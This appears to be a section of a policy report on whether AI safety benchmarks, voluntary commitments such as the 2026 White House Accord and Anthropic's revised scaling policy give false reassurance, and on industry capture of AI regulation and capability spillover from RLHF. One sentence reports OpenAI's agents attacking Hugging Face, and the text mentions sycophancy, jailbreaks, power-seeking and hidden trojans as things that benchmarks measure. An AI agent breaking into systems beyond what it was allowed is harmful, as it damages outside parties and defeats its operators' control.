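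## Whether safety benchmarks and voluntary commitments reassure falsely

A safeguard can arrive on time and still do harm if people think it protects them more than it does. Benchmark scores and company promises are especially prone to this, because a company can publish them on the day it releases a model. Researchers have measured how closely many safety scores correlate with a model's general ability. There is much less evidence that a good score or a reassuring promise leads anyone to take more risk, and most of it comes from accidents in other industries.

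### How a safety score can measure ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether AI models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They began by giving each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them all on the same scale. Then they found the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known in statistics as the first principal component:

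*capability score = w₁ × (result on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (result on benchmark 12).*

Benchmarks that separate the models more clearly get larger weights in a single combined score. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the results, so a model that did well in one subject usually did well in the others.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The researchers classed any correlation below 40 percent as low.

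| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
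| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Many also correlated with the computing power used in training, with correlations of 83.1 percent for TruthfulQA and 91.6 percent for QuALITY. A developer could probably raise these scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. Ren and colleagues would call it safetywashing to advertise such a gain as safety progress, even if nobody meant to mislead.

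Small differences in a test can change the correlation greatly. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −37.3 percent for ambiguous questions and 76.8 percent for questions whose text gives the answer. BBQ includes the clear questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a measure of safety.

The formula for a score can cause the same confusion. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it works out as

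*Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).*

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and its stated confidence is always 60 percent. It is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.24. Another is right 95 percent of the time, but its stated confidence is always 85 percent. It is less well calibrated but gets a much better score, about 0.06, because it is more accurate. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 percent, while a measure of calibration alone correlated at 20.1 percent.

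A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still reflect a real improvement, since more capable models may repeat fewer falsehoods. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) conclude that safety researchers should leave such problems to the people making models more capable and work on the ones that will remain. But a better truthfulness score doesn't show that the total danger has fallen, because the same growth in ability has also given the model more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

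### What critics of the study say

One commenter on the post objected that these correlations describe the history of AI models more than the benchmarks. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their developers have probably given them more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did not improve safety. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for the weapons benchmark could turn positive. Researchers could also get a lower correlation by choosing which models to include.

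One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish cause and may not hold for later models. He defended them as a practical first step toward finding out which safety problems will persist as models improve.

The study's results for base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat or to refuse requests, weaken the objection. Among these models, capability still had a 69.7 percent correlation with TruthfulQA scores and a 64.2 percent correlation with MT-Bench scores. Base models have had little safety training, so it can't explain most of these correlations, though it may help explain why both are more than 10 points higher among chat models.

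Another commenter argued that correlation is the wrong measure, because it shows whether a score rises with capability but not by how much. If the weakest model scored 50 on a safety benchmark and the strongest 52, the correlation could be perfect, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. The relevant measure for safetywashing is how many points a model gains as it becomes more capable. The author largely accepted this too, but the study reports that measure for few benchmarks.

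The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis whenever training methods change. TruthfulQA had correlated less with scale among weaker models, and adamk and colleagues thought the correlation for sycophancy might change in the same way. The study also left out problems that had no established benchmark, such as trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model until something triggers them. It is therefore better evidence that safety scores can mislead than of which scores mislead in 2026.

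### How a faster takeoff would inflate the scores

If a safety score rises with capability, faster capability growth makes safety appear to improve faster. This is an inference from the study, which did not look at takeoff. As an invented example, suppose capability rises by 18 units during takeoff and each unit adds 2 points to a safety score, while safety research adds 1 point a month.

| Length of takeoff | Points from capability | Points from safety research | Average rise per month | Share due to safety research |
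|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 36 | 36 | 2 points | 50% |
| 9 months | 36 | 9 | 5 points | 20% |

In the fast takeoff, safety appears to improve two and a half times as quickly, although researchers work at the same pace. The final score is lower because the total gain is 45 points instead of 72. Fast growth is therefore most likely to mislead people who judge safety by the recent trend, and would be less likely to mislead someone who required a fixed score before release.

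Rapid growth in AI capabilities would quickly worsen scores on safety benchmarks that correlate negatively with capabilities. A company that published its results on two of these, sycophancy and weapons knowledge, would warn the public, so the overall impression depends on which results companies choose to publish. Ren and colleagues suspect that companies under public pressure prefer to publish the flattering ones.

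Choosing the wrong benchmark could also waste computing power. During an intelligence explosion, adamk and colleagues warn, safety researchers may have little of it and could spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter. The researchers would have less time to notice the mistake in a nine-month takeoff than in a three-year one.

### What the White House Accord promises

Many public promises about AI safety contain no score at all. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

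- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure that models don't break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
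- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or how capable they may become, although some of the executives had called for a slower pace.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. Each company can choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't specify a common testing method. As with the Illinois audits, a company could pass because its controls work as designed, even if they are too weak.

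One of the signatories' stated aims is for the four layers to give the companies, their customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a post that the commitments "should give people more confidence" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That confidence would be reasonable if the controls turned out to be strong, but signing the accord doesn't show that they are.

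Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the agreement has more force. Because the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that broke them. After an accident, audit records could also help a court distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Both possibilities would give companies a reason to take the audits seriously. But the FTC might struggle to prove a breach when the main promise is to have "robust" controls. The paper also says that audits will assure the public that companies follow "the highest standards of care", which is more than this kind of audit can show.

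The Cato Institute also thinks the agreement may ease some of the concerns behind calls for more regulation, which it counts as an advantage. For people who think stronger rules are necessary, this reassurance is the main way a weak promise could do harm.

The timing gives this worry some support. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump went from ordering voluntary government reviews in June to endorsing what he called corporate "self-policing" in September, even as demands for regulation grew. But that doesn't show he would otherwise have accepted binding rules, and the Accord allows its four layers to be made law later. At least one signatory also kept asking for more, and two months later Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation.

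### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows how a promise can seem firmer than it is. The original version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage in which the system "implicitly requires" Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures can't keep up. The company dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026.

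Anthropic dropped the commitment mainly to avoid letting less careful rivals set the pace, but its own review of the old policy had also found mixed results. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy had led to stronger safeguards and to similar frameworks at other companies. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. He adds his own criticism that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

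The policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions specifically warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and he holds the company responsible for that impression.

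A commenter on the essay says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had complained that Anthropic was breaking an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. Many of them denied this, and in almost every conversation they pointed to the safety policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

If his account is accurate, employees answered a serious complaint by citing a policy that could be revised, which is good evidence that the promise overstated the protection. His account doesn't show that anyone took more risk as a result, and he seems to have remained suspicious. The effect may have been greater on people who trusted Anthropic more, such as someone deciding whether to work there, but no one has measured it.

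### Restraint without the pledge

Anthropic has continued to hold back some of its work since it dropped the pledge. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Its pauses that summer also came after it dropped the pledge, so for Anthropic at least, a written pledge has not been a good predictor of when it would pause.

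Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. Delaying a release protects customers and outsiders, but it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic's staff from using a model to build the next one. People who hear of the delay could therefore overestimate how much it slows takeoff.

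*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price jumped on the news. Collman and colleagues suspected that companies write reassuring policies partly because an honest account of the risk would put off investors. The jump is some evidence against that, though one day's trading can't show how investors would react to a long pause or an official estimate of the chance of disaster.

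The February policy also replaced some broad promises with dated goals that outsiders can track. One was to build an automated system that could find ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report weaknesses. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set the goal and the test in advance, so the claim is harder to inflate than a general statement about taking safety seriously.

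Even this success took about seven and a half months from when Anthropic set the goal. That would be 83 percent of a 9-month takeoff and 21 percent of a 36-month one. In the faster case, by the time the system was ready, the safeguards it was meant to test might be out of date.

### Whether reassurance makes people careless

The best evidence that reassurance changes behaviour comes from investigations of older technologies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 *Challenger* disaster: an organisation that repeatedly breaks one of its own safety norms without terrible consequences comes to regard the breach as normal, even if nobody acts in bad faith.

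*Challenger*'s booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had recorded damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers from Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them. Managers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but now anyone urging caution had to prove that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

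A safe record is some evidence of safety, and Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as such evidence. If each release of an AI model carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of 20 safe releases in a row is 12 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, the chance is 82 percent. Twenty safe releases are therefore evidence for the lower risk, under which they are nearly seven times as likely. This assumes that the releases are alike, but a new release may differ from earlier ones, as Challenger's launch in freezing weather differed from the shuttle flights before it.

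Formal approval can also reassure falsely. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees acting for the US aviation regulator had done much of the aircraft's safety analysis. Barkett and colleagues argue that after decades of mostly successful cooperation, the regulator trusted Boeing instead of checking for itself, and its managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing cited a subsystem's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots.

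Kroll and colleagues also describe the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted reports of accidents. This effect of misplaced confidence is close to the missing step in the argument about AI.

These cases show that false reassurance can make capable organisations less careful, but not how often it does. Researchers chose them because they ended in disaster and investigators left records, so they exclude companies that trusted their safety procedures just as much but never had an accident. A review of 33 studies, which Barkett and colleagues cite, found normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This makes it less likely that the problem is specific to one industry, but doesn't establish how common it is.

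Barkett and colleagues extend this to AI by analogy. They see the same pressures in AI companies, which race to release models, treat good benchmark results as evidence of safety and largely regulate themselves. They admit that this pattern would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions, and that people in AI worry about disaster more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Kroll and colleagues also want AI developers to learn from past accidents, but they reject the focus on hypothetical future AI, so they would probably object to applying these lessons to takeoff.

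Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or drifting when they revise their safety policies. If they are learning, the revisions should follow new discoveries about safety, but if they are drifting, the revisions should follow moves by competitors and become more permissive. Anthropic's February revision fits both, because it made the company's restraint depend on its competitors but also followed two years of finding out how hard it is to measure biological risk. Someone would have to compare many revisions at several companies to find a pattern.

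### How speed changes the harm

The remedies differ in how well they would work in a fast takeoff. Ren and colleagues want anyone who proposes a safety benchmark to publish its correlation with capability, which takes little time to calculate once the models have been tested. Barkett and colleagues want companies to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models, and independent investigators to publish what they find. In a fast takeoff, those investigators would have less time to examine each model.

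Drift has less time to build up in a nine-month takeoff, which might include only a few releases. But each new model would also differ more from the last, and a company might still trust its safe record.

False reassurance from benchmarks and commitments probably grows as takeoff gets faster. Safety scores that correlate with capability would rise faster, and promises made before takeoff would soon apply to very different models. No source has measured this. It is an inference from the 2024 correlations and from how long audits and safeguards take, and it assumes that people take more risk because of a good score or a signed promise.

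## Whether industry captures AI regulation, and how speed changes that

Some safety laws are weak because legislators misjudged the danger. Others may be weak, or strict in ways that mainly hurt competitors, because the companies they cover wanted them that way. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries normally acquire the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reads this as a tendency for rules to drift over time towards what small, well-organised industry groups prefer, not as proof that all regulation is futile.

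### What counts as capture

People who accuse AI companies of capture usually mean that established firms want strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a law that serves the public interest isn't capture even if companies lobbied for it. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to establish what the public interest required and show that companies changed the result.

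In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most didn't believe that companies had already captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

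Only three papers discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two were doubtful. According to one, developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers against competitors because they hadn't yet made their products commercially successful, which is less true now. According to the other, the idea made no sense in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

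The experts also said which channels of influence mattered most:

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
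| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Paying for sponsored articles or hosting events with news outlets | 7 |

Companies can subtly set the agenda for regulation. One expert thought voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military on its own statistics.

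These figures count the interviews in which people named a channel and don't measure how much any channel has changed the law. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a law on frontier models.

### What news coverage can show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool that experts had collected while discussing the subject. The other 75 came from a Google News search for coverage of AI policy around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. From the 24,629 results, they kept only articles from Reuters, which had ranked first in a study of news quality. They filtered these by headline to 181, then sampled the 75 from across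 the three search periods.

Two researchers coded each article separately, using a list of patterns of influence. The final list had 27, including lobbying, hiring former officials, retaliating against whistleblowers and exaggerating what AI can do. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44 and chose none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any pattern they couldn't agree on.

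This left 249 instances. The largest categories were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law. Companies disregarded existing laws in 17 percent of the articles and interpreted them contentiously in 14 percent, mostly in antitrust, privacy, copyright and employment. The most common arguments against regulation were that it stifles innovation (16 percent) and that it creates red tape (15 percent).

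The study gives other researchers a list of the kinds of pressure reporters have described, but it can't show how common capture is. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' pool but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on who picks the articles. The headline filter included the names of large technology companies, which probably favoured stories about them, but the data can't include private meetings that no reporter hears about.

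Many of the instances also don't meet Wei and colleagues' definition. A company that breaks copyright law hasn't captured a regulator unless a bad policy follows. Birhane and colleagues say they can't link the patterns to regulatory outcomes, but they want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than these counts can support.

### Why AI safety rules are exposed

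Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, cited in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives three reasons why AI is especially open to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three apply strongly to safety rules for frontier models, because officials have to judge systems that only the developers can examine in full.

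Companies can also influence the research that officials use. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in obscuring the evidence, so that it can deny risks and delay action. It criticises a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of that article's 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to for-profit companies. The article's argument could still be right, since rules based on poor evidence can also do harm, but a company that opposes regulation benefits for as long as legislators wait for better evidence.

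Sincere concern about catastrophe can also be useful to companies. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, argues that worry about extreme risks brought governments closer to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which people with moral motives campaign for a rule that others profit from. Both arguments are reasons to examine who benefits from a safety rule, but a rule that benefits a company can still protect the public.

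### Years of lobbying or weeks of advice

A slow takeoff would give companies years to influence their regulators. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts expected companies to hire more officials once AI rules existed, because the officials who wrote the first rules would have valuable contacts. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when that field was also new, and said few credible leaders on AI policy would refuse an industry job after leaving government. As an invented example, if companies hired 15 percent of the remaining officials who wrote the first rules each year, they would have hired about 11 percent of the original group after nine months, 39 percent after three years and 80 percent after ten.

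Compliance costs could also make it harder for smaller companies to compete, as each amendment adds staff, reports and committees. A monitoring programme that costs $50 million a year would take 10 percent of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual sales, but only 0.1 percent at a company with $50 billion.

A fast takeoff would leave less time for any of this, but governments would depend more on developers for information. If models changed every few weeks, published research would be out of date, and officials might have to ask a company what its newest system could do. They would also have less time for the usual protections against capture. Wei and colleagues recommend giving outside groups more access to policymaking but warn that consulting more people can slow it down. One of their experts thought industry had the most influence at the earliest stage, before a draft exists.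 In an emergency, a company with a draft ready could have a large advantage.

The interviews support parts of both accounts, including the expected hiring and the current gap in information. No source compares capture in a fast takeoff with capture in a slow one. It is an inference that compliance costs would build up over a long takeoff, and another that governments would defer to developers in a short one. The export controls of June 2026 are evidence against the second inference, because the Trump administration acted quickly against Anthropic instead of deferring to it.

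### California's audit laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies. One of their sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work:

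- AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check whether an AI company's controls comply with California law. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations" once they have shown that they know how to assess AI risks.

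OpenAI endorsed both bills only on the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed them, so the endorsement can't have shaped the text, though the company could have influenced earlier drafts in private. The industry was also divided over the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it thought separate Californian standards would add to a patchwork of regulation.

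Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, which is an important weakness. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company may commission one mainly to help its defence and would then benefit from a lenient auditor. One of Wei and colleagues' experts warned that auditors who attend the same events as AI companies can come to share their outlook, which rules about financial independence would not prevent. Still, none of this shows that companies made the laws weak, so capture is unproven here.

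Newsom went further within days, signing an executive order on 18 September that moved parts of the new system forward to 2027. It gave the state agency until 16 November to recommend whether California should station auditors inside frontier AI companies, independently verify their safety frameworks, require a "kill switch" or widen incident reporting. Here, urgency led a government to consider stricter rules. But the agency had only 59 days to examine these proposals with outside experts, so the result would depend heavily on how independent those experts were.

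Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a law that bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Newsom signed it on 30 September despite opposition led by the business group CalChamber. The White House Accord had left AI companies largely to police themselves the day before, so industry influence can evidently differ a great deal between governments in the same country.

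### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI used to want less state regulation. It lobbied against SB 53, California's law on frontier models. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, it urged the state not to duplicate safety rules that already existed elsewhere, noting that it planned to sign the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2025). It also warned that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not.

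A year later, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity, and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, said the added costs could form a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. The law's requirement to publish a safety framework applies only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so these costs would keep out small start-ups only if legislators extended the rules to them. Until then, rivals just above the threshold would have the most to lose.

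In September OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, proposed common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the rules to cover only the "handful" of laboratories building the most capable systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the plan resembled European rules that Brussels had just agreed to scale back.

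Critics close to the White House argue that AI companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane's exemption for small developers partly addresses this concern, but the leading companies could still strongly influence what counts as adequate safety. People who warn of capture may also have their own interests. Wei and colleagues point out that some corporate warnings about capture seem to serve the companies that issue them.

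OpenAI has since backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, though not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An independent organisation would have to decide whether a company's safety measures were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That goes further than the Illinois audits, which check only compliance. A company that wanted a token audit would have little reason to support the federal version, unless it expected to influence what "acceptable" meant.

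A better example for critics is SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that the bill would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if they acted intentionally or recklessly.

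Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $5 billion accident by 1 percentage point. A company that would have to pay for the accident saves $50 million on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. If the law protects the company from paying, the safeguard saves it nothing, unless a court would call the company reckless for not having it. Supporting such a law isn't capture by itself, but passing it because of industry pressure could well be.

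### Whether industry support shows that a rule is workable

Lehane argues that state laws can demonstrate "what workable safeguards look like". Companies do know a lot about what is technically possible, and a rule doesn't protect people if no company can follow it. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said companies may want sensible regulation simply because badly designed rules are bad for business.

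But a company's support shows only that it expects to cope with the rule. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to catch up while they avoid further investment. OpenAI's request to California is consistent with this motive. The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would impose similar costs on its rivals. OpenAI may also have made the request because it had learned from a serious accident, as its agents had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier.

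The two-part definition doesn't require anyone to settle which motive was stronger. If monitoring catches break-ins that companies would otherwise miss, the public benefits even if OpenAI also gains an advantage. Legislators would learn more by asking whether the rule makes its supporters do anything new, and whether people with no stake in the outcome helped set the standard.

### Rules that are too lax or too exclusive

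A captured rule that is too lax raises the risk of catastrophe fairly directly, because it lets companies keep dangerous practices and may reassure people enough to prevent a stronger rule. A captured rule that shuts out too many companies could raise or lower that risk, because fewer companies would build dangerous systems but each would have more power.

Suppose ten companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If costly rules drive out seven of them, the total falls to 14 percent. But the remaining three may become less careful, because customers have fewer competitors to switch to and fewer outsiders can examine their models. If the risk from each rises above about 16 percent, the total risk will be higher than it was before the rules.

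The effect is probably smaller, because the cost of training already keeps most companies from building frontier models. Shutting out a start-up that could never have built a dangerous model doesn't make AI safer. It may do harm later if the established companies use their extra profits to lobby for weaker rules.

### How speed changes the harm

In the earlier invented example, a reporting rule reduced the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points in a slow takeoff and 1 point in a fast one. If capture removes half of that benefit, the reduction shrinks by 3 points in a slow takeoff but only half a point in a fast one, because even a good rule would have achieved little in the time available.

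Capture can also make a government less likely to order a halt. Let *a* be the number of percentage points by which industry influence lowers the chance of a halt in a slow takeoff, and *b* the number in a fast one. Each point costs 0.2 of a point of safety, so capture does more harm in the fast takeoff if

*0.5 + 0.2b > 3 + 0.2a, or b − a > 12.5.*

Dependence on developers would therefore have to lower the chance of a halt by at least 12.5 percentage points more in a fast takeoff than years of lobbying would in a slow one. That is a large difference, but a developer might sway a government that much if the government had no other source of information on how dangerous a model was. Officials with their own testers and a right to inspect the model would be much harder to sway.

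A faster takeoff probably reduces the harm that industry capture does through ordinary laws and barriers to competition, and increases the harm it does through emergency decisions. Both claims are inferences from how these channels work, and no source has measured which effect is larger.

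## How far safety research also advances capabilities

Safety researchers and paying customers both want a model to do what people ask of it. A method that makes a model safer may therefore also make it more useful, and speed up the development of dangerous models. The longest argument about such capability spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and companies then used to turn language models into chatbots. That argument took place in 2023 and involved models that are now old, but people still argue about newer methods in much the same terms.

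### The dispute over human feedback

A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare several of its answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Raters usually prefer useful, harmless answers, so RLHF tends to make the model both more useful and less harmful.

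Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. He intended it as groundwork for harder methods, in which AI systems would help people judge answers too complicated for them to check alone. He thought of starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

In 2023 he argued that this work had done little to speed up AI. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it, and many other people were already looking for ways to make models useful. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he thought, and companies would have turned to RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that between 2017 and 2020 he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few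 days. (Three-tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.)

A critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become the fastest-growing consumer application on record. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of that. Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked, was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system.

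Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first appeared. The critic was counting all spending on AI in 2023, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI.

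### What would have happened without it

Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, including its free and convenient interface. Two earlier OpenAI models allow a comparison of the training methods, but only a rough one, because the models may also have learned from different data. OpenAI had trained one to imitate the best-rated answers and the other with RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests in which the RLHF model was only modestly better.

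The critic thought such tests measured the wrong thing. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in early 2023, behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, while others blamed poor training data. If the critic was right, RLHF was valuable mainly because it stopped a model from embarrassing its owner, so the same improvement would have made the model both safer and more commercially valuable. Average scores on ordinary questions would hardly show this benefit.

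To estimate the spillover from safety research, let *W* be the number of weeks by which ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward, *f* the share of this due to RLHF, and *c* the share of RLHF's effect that nobody else would have supplied. Then

*weeks of acceleration = W × f × c.*

With the critic's midpoint of 12 weeks, his value of one half for *f*, and an invented value of one half for *c*, the answer is three weeks. With Christiano's midpoint of 2.5 weeks, it is about four days. That may be slightly too low, because Christiano's estimate already allows for some replacement by other companies.

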